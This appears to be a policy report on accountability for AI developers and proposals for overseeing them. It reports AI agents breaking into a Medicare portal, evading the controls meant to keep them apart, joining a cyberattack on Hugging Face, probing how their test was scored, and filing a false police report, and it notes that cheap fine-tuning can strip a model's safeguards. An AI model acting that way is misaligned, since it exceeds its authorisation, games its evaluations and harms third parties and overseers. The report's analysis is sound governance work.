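There is fairly wide agreement about who the main actors are. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Except when naming their overall concerns, the experts considered only the risks they knew about, so 34 to 163 people assessed each one.

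The experts rated how responsible each of seven groups was for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose AI received a median of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did on most. Members of the public affected by AI received 2 or 3 on most risks, although the experts rated them among the most vulnerable to harm, with medians of 4 or 5 on a similar scale. One expert wrote that these people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

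Saeri and colleagues point out that in aviation and medicine, as in AI, the people exposed to the risks are not the ones who must address them. Airline passengers, for example, cannot inspect an aircraft's engines. In both industries, mandatory standards, inspections and lawsuits put pressure on those who can reduce the risks. Comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing.

A high rating for governments does not establish that the experts thought governments were able to act. The survey defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for a single number. An expert might believe that a regulator has a strong obligation to prevent cyberattacks by AI agents (5), little capability to do so (2) and almost no part in causing them (1). The average is about 2.7, but an expert who cares most about obligation could reasonably answer 5.

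The experts were also specialists in AI risk, 79 per cent came from Europe or North America, and some had nominated themselves. Other people might give users or deployers more of the responsibility. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, disagreement about who should act is largely about values, so more data would not settle it.

They also warn of an "accountability sink", in which so many people share a responsibility that nobody takes it on. They would keep the main responsibility with developers and governments and treat everyone else's precautions as extra protection.

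### Who answers for a modified model?

It is harder to tell who is responsible for a model's behaviour when a deployer changes the model. A hospital that writes instructions for a chatbot has changed only the context in which the model works. If the hospital trains the model further on its own records, it may change the model's behaviour in ways the developer never tested. The hospital should then answer for the effects of that training, and the developer for faults that already existed.

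The European Commission tried to draw this line in its July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act. As a rough test, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties, for the modification only, if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. A hospital modifying that model might use 10^21, which is 10,000 times less than the threshold.

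The computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to the danger. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They did this through OpenAI's own service, so OpenAI could have refused the examples or monitored how customers used the modified model. Companies have since improved their defences, but a modification that is tiny by the Commission's measure can still greatly affect safety.

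If a model's weights are public, the original developer cannot block any use of it. The developer has to find out before publication what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards, and it may share the blame for an attack it could easily have foreseen.

Publishing a model's weights also eliminates some of the evidence needed for accountability. OpenAI could connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face because it ran them on systems it controlled and had kept records. The developer of an open-weight model has no records of what other people do with it, so a victim may never learn who was responsible. But independent researchers can examine an open-weight model without asking permission, and Hugging Face's staff relied on one when commercial models refused to help them investigate. For a model that can carry out serious attacks, the loss of usage records seems to outweigh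 these benefits.

### The Medicare portal

In one case, accountability failed even though nobody disputed who had acted once the facts were known. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards typical of public models was researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of Australian government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next. The agent tried to get unpublished data from a government health institute and failed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

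The agent found that it could run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, created a small test file, and retrieved some non-public statistics. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords.

OpenAI found the breach in August, when it reviewed billions of agent runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The agency's staff opened the message the next afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it during the 88 days after the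 agent did, including at least 34 days after OpenAI recorded the incident.

The government was also slow. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email. A briefing for the responsible minister rated it "low impact". On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September.

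A Senate committee then asked Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to appear, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026). On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a different parliamentary committee in Sydney and began with an apology. Altman had declined to attend, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports.

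Kwon said his colleagues had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone. They had also thought of the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical staff, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI would now notify victims at once, even with partial information, and had told New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. He also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. This is sensible, but it shifts some of the burden to the people whose systems OpenAI's agents had entered.

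In Bovens's terms, there was no forum for almost three months, because nobody outside OpenAI knew there was anything to ask about. OpenAI explained itself publicly only after the government had disclosed the breach, and through an executive less senior than the one the senators had asked for. Once the inquiries began, Australia had a forum that could question and criticise the company.

No consequences followed the breach. Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026), citing the Australian broadcaster ABC, reports that OpenAI had probably committed no crime under Australian law. The usual federal offence of unauthorised access to data requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. No human at OpenAI seems to have met either condition, which left a culpability gap much like the one Matthias described. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards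 and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government had learned of the breach in September and could have reported it.

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. He promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties, under a law the government plans to introduce next year. The government will also consider a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, which would apply to a developer that had not taken reasonable steps. This would close the culpability gap because the developer would be at fault for not taking precautions, even if nobody had intended the break-in.

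Critics doubt the plan will go far enough. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted by Qubit, thinks fines will not deter very rich companies and wants their executives to face criminal liability. David Shoebridge of the Greens complained that the government never does more than consider the toughest measures. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government published the review's recommendations without its findings. Australians therefore do not know what the review concluded about OpenAI's conduct or the government's.

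### Inside the company

The agents that entered the Medicare portal and Hugging Face were both being used internally at OpenAI. Millions of users can find faults in a released model and complain about them, but a model used only inside a company has no outside users to do this. The company decides what to monitor and record, and often whether anyone else will hear about a failure. In Australia, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to tell victims, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

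Hugging Face detected its intruder within days, so a forum formed much sooner than in the Medicare case. OpenAI's explanation was also fuller. METR and Redwood checked part of it, but they checked very little of what OpenAI's staff had known in May and June. Because Hugging Face chose not to sue, any consequences for OpenAI beyond embarrassment and the cost of its own repairs now depend on lawsuits by others.

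Many of the undisclosed losses of control that California alleges in its lawsuit may have been trivial, but outsiders could not judge that until someone with legal powers asked about them.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, also has such powers. It confirmed on 30 September that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It is looking for unfair or deceptive conduct and harm to consumers.

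The investigation has since grown. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), the fullest account, reports that on 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation also covers METR, the research group that both companies have used to examine their incidents, so the FTC may be able to test how independent those examinations were.

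By 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and set no date for the testimony. An investigation does not mean that anyone has broken the law, but the possibility of consequences can affect a company before any penalty does. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors that the investigation could be costly and might force it to change how its models are designed.

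Consumer protection law is poorly suited to this case. It fits a company that advertised its models as safe while hiding evidence that they were not, but Hugging Face and Services Australia were not consumers whom OpenAI had misled. For a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, the FTC can usually obtain only an order to stop, and the company risks fines only if it later disobeys that order. The investigation's main value may be the documents it uncovers.

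Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told Reuters in September that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots do, and that the records showed systems following instructions, not acting on their own, Infobae reports. If so, the responsibility gap that philosophers debate would not arise. But his reading of the records is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that some of OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face lay outside their task and joined in anyway. Ferguson's case for holding companies responsible does not depend on that reading, because a company can be responsible for running a dangerous agent whether or not the agent followed instructions.

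### Governments that need the companies

A body that holds AI developers to account must be willing to use its powers, and a government that wants something from those developers may be less willing. The Straits Times says Australia's government is keen to attract investment from American AI companies. After the Medicare breach, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, argued that Australia had to engage with frontier developers to have any influence over the technology. HeadTopics reports that he had met Altman in early September, about a week before OpenAI's email. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by the time they met. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it, but the government, which relied on friendly contact with the company, did not learn of the breach that way.

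Dependence does not always keep officials quiet. Albanese publicly criticised OpenAI, and his government has refused AI companies the copyright exemption they wanted. Ferguson also co-chairs a White House task force that has ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the task force as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation, so he has to serve two aims that may conflict.

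Governments also depend on developers for information. Services Australia learned from OpenAI what the agent had done, and searched its own records to check that OpenAI's account was complete. Saeri and colleagues fear that developers and governments, the two groups their experts held most responsible, could weaken their safeguards at the same time. Competition gives developers a reason to take fewer precautions and lobby for weaker rules, and a government worried about falling behind may agree to those rules.

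Accountability is harder to enforce across borders. The agent ran in an American company's systems and entered a server in Australia. Australian committees could invite Altman but could not in practice compel him to leave California. American officials could compel him, but they had less reason to care about Medicare, and California's law on reporting incidents does not require a developer to warn foreign victims. If the organisations OpenAI has notified worldwide each had to rely on their own country's laws, many would find that those laws did not cover the case or could not be enforced against the company.

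A country with a large market has some power over foreign companies because it can set conditions for doing business there. The EU already does this, and Australia's planned law could do the same. Small countries have less to bargain with, but an AI agent can enter their systems even if its developer sells nothing there.

### When AI does the work

Many of the bodies that hold organisations to account learn of wrongdoing because an insider refuses to take part or tells an outsider. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work analysing drone footage for the American military, and some resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract. The employees' objections mattered because the company needed its engineers.

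Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that power stays dispersed partly because economies and states need people's labour and consent. Workers can strike, and voters can remove a government. AI could weaken this check by doing the work instead. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) takes the argument to its extreme. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse. A leader with enough obedient AI systems might not need them. Developers may have such systems before anyone else does, so the paper calls for rules about who inside a company can use its strongest models, and for what.

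On average, experts in the Delphi study put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030 through the concentration of power at 18 per cent if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and at 11 per cent if they took cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable political disaster such as the global collapse of democracy. These figures are opinions, and specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. So far there is much better evidence that employees have restrained companies than that AI has removed that restraint.

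AI agents also usually leave written records, a kind of evidence that human employees do not create. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in such records although nobody had complained. The week before the Sydney hearing, the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search them for other incidents. This may catch things that a tired or frightened employee would miss, but the company owns the records and its own models do the searching.

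A developer could also train its models to refuse harmful work or report it. A few of OpenAI's agents declined to join the attack on Hugging Face, but hundreds of others took part. Reporting is also risky. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a murder. An employee who did that would have to explain it to the police and might face charges. The model can't be held to account in either way, so Anthropic has to answer for it.

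## What are the main proposals for overseeing AI developers, and where do their supporters disagree?

Outsiders learned of most of the 2026 incidents after the damage was done. Many reformers therefore want someone outside the company to be able to step in earlier, but they disagree about who and how early. Five proposals cover most of the range: light rules while governments build expertise, licensed private verifiers, a federal law that lets a judge halt a model, government approval before training or release, and an international halt to the most advanced development.

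### Prepare now, regulate later

The lightest proposal is from Winter and Bullock (2026), who argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend whatever it takes to be ready to oversee AI later. They think AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years, but nobody can say yet what such systems will be able to do or how best to control them. They also argue that governments will eventually have to oversee a technology with such large military uses, and that it takes years to hire experts and set up secure ways of handling information.

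The developer would still decide what to train and release. It would publish information that is safe to share, send more sensitive details to a federal agency, let auditors check its precautions, and not punish employees who report dangers. Winter and Bullock consider this a small burden. By their count, a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

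These rules would penalize a developer for hiding information, but they would not yet give the government a general power to stop a dangerous model. The government could prepare such a power through "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a rule might require stronger isolation once any model has escaped from a test.

Winter and Bullock would spend money on preparation even if there were a 95 per cent chance of wasting it. A $1 billion programme with a 5 per cent chance of helping is worth the money, on average, if the help would be worth more than $20 billion, which is little compared with the cost of a catastrophe. They worry much more about slowing innovation than about spending tax money.

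They also want an agency, not the legislature, to define which models the rules cover. SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on one whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the definition quickly, whereas California would have needed a new law.

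The plan's main weakness is that it sets no test for when preparation should end. Winter and Bullock accept that stronger rules may become necessary if serious dangers appear, but they did not define how serious the dangers must be. They wrote in April, before OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal and Hugging Face, and someone could reasonably think that the time for stronger rules has now come. Winter and Bullock can answer that ignorant governments write bad rules. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. This is a good argument for hiring experts, which every other proposal also needs, but a weaker one for delay, because regulators such as HSE learned much of what they know by regulating.

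### Private verifiers with a public licence

Governments that lack experts could license private organisations to check AI developers. Two California bills from 2025 took this approach. SB 813 proposed that the state approve independent bodies to certify AI developers, and its original version offered certified developers some protection against injury lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with rules for their conduct.

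The most detailed version is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), now in the U.S. House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and license "independent verification organizations". These organizations would examine only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

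An organisation that wanted a licence as a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain how it would test a developer's precautions and get any faults corrected. An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company follows its own framework, but a verifier would also judge whether the framework was good enough. If it approved inadequate precautions, it would lose its licence, unless it had pointed out the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

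The bill defines "good enough" leniently. The precautions need only ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $100 billion and expected catastrophic losses of $40 billion, and a $1 billion precaution would halve those losses. The developer could skip the precaution and still meet the definition. Britain's *Edwards* test would require the precaution, because its cost is far less than the $20 billion in expected losses it would prevent. The definition also ignores who gets the benefits, so it would not satisfy Hansson, who thinks a risk must work to the advantage of the people exposed to it.

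The bill also has the problem with definitions that worries Winter and Bullock. Officials could raise the thresholds that determine which models and companies it covers, but could not lower them if smaller models became dangerous.

Critics of private verification fear that developers will hire the most lenient verifiers. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, calls this "evaluator shopping". It suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that evaluators be paid from a common fund. These measures would help more than the threat of losing a licence, because catastrophes are rare and a lax verifier might go unnoticed and keep its licence for years.

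Verifiers also need a reliable way to measure risk. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's plan for a federal law because the plan's risk tests, comparable reports and outside audits depend on groundwork that it leaves out. Licences depend on the same groundwork, because until verifiers agree on how to measure a model's danger, approval from one may mean much less than approval from another.

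### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's June 2026 framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a report on these risks every six months. An independent evaluator would see the full report and publish its own view, including any disagreement.

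The framework lists several ways to stop an unsafe model but doesn't recommend one over the others. In the most demanding version, an agency could block a developer's next model if the developer had skipped a required report, hired an unqualified evaluator or given the evaluator too little access. In extreme cases the agency could restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, the framework suggests that the agency might have to ask a court for these measures.

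In October, Politico reported that Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the bill's main provisions. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

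Anthropic told Reuters that the bill represents its framework, but the bill's reported power to halt a model is narrower than the framework's strongest option. A missing report or an obstructed evaluator would apparently not be enough to justify a halt. Automated research, one of the framework's four dangers, is also not on the list of causes that could justify one.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar power, which Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) and the bill itself describe:

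| | Anthropic's draft, as reported | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The commerce secretary, by emergency order |
| When the developer can object | Before the judge decides | After the order, at a fast hearing where the secretary must justify it |
| Size of the danger | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
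| Causes that count | A biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control | The same, plus help with other weapons of mass destruction or cyber weapons, and serious crimes a model commits without human oversight |
| Effect on other federal bodies | They may not suspend a model | They may not restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk |

A developer that disobeyed an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could pay up to $10 million per violation per day, and deliberate disobedience would be a crime.

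Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. Critics object that a company Congress is trying to regulate has proposed a very high bar for stopping it. Anthropic's best reply is that officials can misuse such a power, and it has some experience of this fear. On 12 June it suspended two of its models because of American export controls, and it did not restore access until 1 July, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

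A judge would protect a developer against political pressure just as well if the threshold for seeking a halt were lower, for example if the Commerce Department could seek one whenever a developer obstructed its evaluator. Anthropic's reply is therefore a good argument for involving the courts, but it does little to justify waiting for a billion-dollar danger.

### Would the bill have stopped the attack on Hugging Face?

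Anthropic's draft would allow a halt only for a "foreseeable" and "imminent" risk of harm on the scale in the table. Two of the listed causes were present in July, when OpenAI's agents evaded the controls meant to keep them apart and carried out a cyberattack.

The difficulty is meeting the bill's threshold for harm. Nobody was hurt, and the $100 million in computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive requested was not an estimate of the damage and is only a tenth of the threshold.

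Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that no incident the leading developers have disclosed has caused over $1 billion in damage. But the legal test concerns what might happen next, so on 12 July a judge would have had to ask what the agents could still do. Many companies download models from Hugging Face, so an intruder who secretly altered those models could spread the damage widely. However, METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, and there is no public evidence that they were about to do anything like this.

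The answer also depends on how likely the harm must be, and press accounts of the draft don't include a figure. The government might have had a case if a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 billion were enough, but not if the loss had to be more likely than not. A regulator can attach a probability to a disaster of this size, as HSE does in its limit for accidents that kill 50 people. On what is publicly known, the attack probably would not have met the draft's test, or the FRONTIER Act's test for an emergency order, which has the same threshold.

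Even a clear case for a halt would have come too late, because OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until days after the attack ended. An evaluator that visited periodically might not have been there at the time, and its 72-hour deadline for reporting a danger would start only after it finished its assessment. A halt could have helped Hugging Face only if someone outside OpenAI had learned of the warnings in May and June and understood them better than OpenAI did.

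A duty to report those warnings might therefore have been more useful than a power to halt the model, and the two plans differ considerably on reporting. Anthropic's framework follows the existing state laws, which count a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control of a frontier model. Under that rule, an agent's unauthorized access to the internet in May might have been a reportable incident, although the bill does not define "loss of control" and OpenAI could have disputed whether the term applied.

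### Approval before training or release

Some legislators want to act before an emergency. In 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory tests run by the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part before releasing it. The developer would have to hand over its code, training data and model weights on request, and would face steep daily fines if it did not comply.

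Compulsory testing differs from licensing because a government could require a test without making the developer pass it. Under a full licensing system, officials could refuse to approve a model, as drug regulators can with a medicine. The senators' bill would leave the decision on licensing for later by asking the department to plan a permanent system of oversight.

Other legislators would intervene before training. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The bill would also ban the release of superintelligence, which it defines by several abilities, such as speeding up AI research and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. Some misbehaving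 agents might already have the second ability, so the ban's scope would depend largely on how many of the abilities a model needed to have. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill against models that could improve themselves, with criminal penalties for employees who release unauthorised systems or disable their safeguards.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes a system between Anthropic's draft and licensing. A regulator would write the safety standards, which could become stricter but never weaker. Government staff would test models and inspect each large developer from the start. The regulator could also intervene in an emergency not anticipated in the standards, if a court promptly reviewed its decision.

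Winter and Bullock object that strict rules can do more harm than the danger they are meant to prevent. They argue that excessive regulation of nuclear power kept coal and gas plants running, and that the resulting air pollution probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths. An AI regulator that delayed a useful medical model might do similar damage, and nobody could identify the victims. Häggström would reply that a developer who cannot show that a model is safe has no right to risk everyone else's lives. Both arguments depend on how large the danger is. Winter and Bullock's example is a serious warning if a model is about as dangerous as a power station, but it is much less persuasive if the model could cause human extinction.

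A second objection is that officials who can refuse to license a model can also punish a company they dislike or demand favours from it. But refusing to pass a licensing law may not prevent that. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* points out that in June the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's strongest models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a licensing system in all but name. Developers might have more protection under a law with published criteria and a right of appeal than under such informal pressure.

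### An international halt

A national licence cannot stop a developer in another country. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They think the world should stop trying to build AI much more capable than people until someone knows how to control it.

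The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. It would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to enforce. People could keep using today's AI systems. Governments would place large groups of AI chips in registered facilities, where inspectors could check how the chips were being used. If a country broke the treaty, the others could respond with increasingly severe measures, including force against its computing hardware as a last resort.

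Winter and Bullock warn that if democracies restrict AI, authoritarian countries will keep developing it. This is a strong objection to a halt in America alone, but a weaker one to a treaty that includes China, provided each side can detect the other's cheating.

Detecting violations is the hardest part of the treaty. Advanced chips come from a few factories, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Research is much easier to conceal, because a few people with modest computers can discover a better way to train a model. Each discovery would make permitted training runs more dangerous, so the treaty's limit might have to keep falling. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that technical progress could undermine the agreement and that the political will for it does not exist. Winter and Bullock see no realistic chance of it becoming law soon. A sudden disaster might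 change that, though a treaty drafted in a panic would probably be worse than one governments had studied beforehand.

### Should Congress override the states?

Any federal law must also settle whether it pre-empts, or replaces, the laws of California, New York and Illinois on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

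Obernolte and Trahan then tried a narrower approach. Their first draft, in June, would have stopped states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Anthropic's draft would override state rules in much the same areas, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

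The reported draft is awkward for Anthropic, whose framework opposes pre-emption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strictest measures. The draft seems to fall short of that. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework, Anthropic says pre-emption should be "surgical", leaving states free to act on matters such as child safety.

Technology companies complain about following many different laws. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told a panel on 1 December that some states require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He argued that such conflicts are hardest on small businesses. These points support a single national law on chatbots and children more strongly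 than one on frontier models, because the frontier laws cover only large companies and copy most of their definitions from one another.

His association estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from the faster spread of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity.

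Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told the same panel that states had acted because Congress had not. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but opposes a three-year freeze, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". ARI (2026) and many other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the FRONTIER Act, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

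Trahan has since moved towards the critics' position. On 19 November she published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would let a state law stay in force if it protected people better than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

It can be hard to tell whether a federal or state law is more protective. Suppose Congress required developers to report any loss of control within ten days. That law would cover more incidents than New York's, which covers a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, but New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter. A court might reach different answers depending on whether it compared the laws as a whole or rule by rule. The simplest solution would be for Congress to adopt the broader definition and the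 shorter deadline. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center recommends something close to this, asking Congress to match the strongest state protections.

### What can pass?

The Senate has had no more success than the House. In September, its negotiators discussed a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

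Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto by President Trump, so a law probably needs Republican support.

Democrats also have several plans. Besides the bills from Sanders, Casar and Khanna, Crowell & Moring list one by Ted Lieu that would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown. Mark Warner would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead the testing of models. Maria Cantwell wants prompt reports of safety incidents, including loss of control over agents. These proposals could fit into one law, but they give the main job to different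 agencies, and the committees that oversee those agencies will each want to write the bill.

Ted Cruz, the Republican who has chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Existing laws offer them a starting point. Published safety frameworks and risk assessments recur in rules across the US and abroad, CSIS found, but there is no such agreement about who may stop a model.

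### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) at Georgetown University suggest in *AI Governance at the Frontier* that proposals be compared by what each must assume to work. They ask which risks matter and who should oversee them, who gets which tasks and can carry them out, and whether the chosen tools would achieve the goal. They examined five earlier American proposals this way, including SB 1047 and a plan by OpenAI. Most of the proposals relied on finding enough skilled people and on sound procedures inside companies and governments, but they differed on which techniques best reduce the danger.

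Under the newer proposals, private verifiers, Anthropic's evaluators and a licensing agency all need tests that can tell dangerous models from safe ones. If the tests are poor, a verifier will approve the wrong models, a judge will have no reliable evidence, and an agency will either refuse everything or guess. A halt depends less on testing, because inspectors count chips and operations instead of judging what a model can do.

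Developers' own experience with tests is discouraging, since Claude Opus 4.6 was too good at hacking for Anthropic's tests to measure. A government could find out whether outside evaluators do better by asking several of them to assess the same model separately, recording their predictions, and comparing those with the following year's incidents. Accurate predictions should make supporters of a halt more willing to let careful development continue. If the evaluators disagreed or missed the worst problems, supporters of private verification should want tighter limits until the tests improved.

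Narayanan and colleagues left out the question of when to act because the proposals they studied rarely discussed it. That question now divides people more than almost any other. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, has mapped nine strategies for safely reaching a world with powerful AI. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues judge each strategy by how it handles three dangers: AI that takes control, wars that grow out of competition over AI, and a small group using AI to gain too much power. They trace many differences between the strategies to factual questions, such as how fast AI will improve and how much it will change the balance of power between countries.

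The speed of AI progress matters most to Winter and Bullock's plan. They accept that most of their preparations would be unnecessary if progress levelled off, and that regulation may be unavoidable if transformative AI is close. METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier is a reason to prepare over a shorter period. If that pace continued through 2027, governments might not have time to build expertise before they needed it. A long slowdown would give supporters of a halt a reason to accept lighter rules.

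Whether countries can check on each other is also partly a factual question, which they could study before signing a treaty. America and China could each try to hide a training run of an agreed size in their own data centres while the other's inspectors looked for it. If the inspectors found nearly all of the hidden runs, critics could no longer dismiss a treaty as unenforceable, though they might still oppose it. If they missed half, a halt would mainly restrain the side that complied. The two countries would learn little from such a trial about detecting secret research on better training methods, which needs fewer chips.

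Delaney and colleagues find that better cybersecurity at AI companies helps under almost every strategy. Increasing America's lead over China is more controversial because it looks less useful to people who think peace depends on a balance of power.

No experiment can decide how much danger is worth accepting for new medicines or greater wealth. Winter and Bullock presume that new technology is good because it usually has been, while supporters of the precautionary principle want proof of safety first. The historical record is relevant to the first view, but it includes no technology that could have ended human history, so people will disagree about how much weight to give it.

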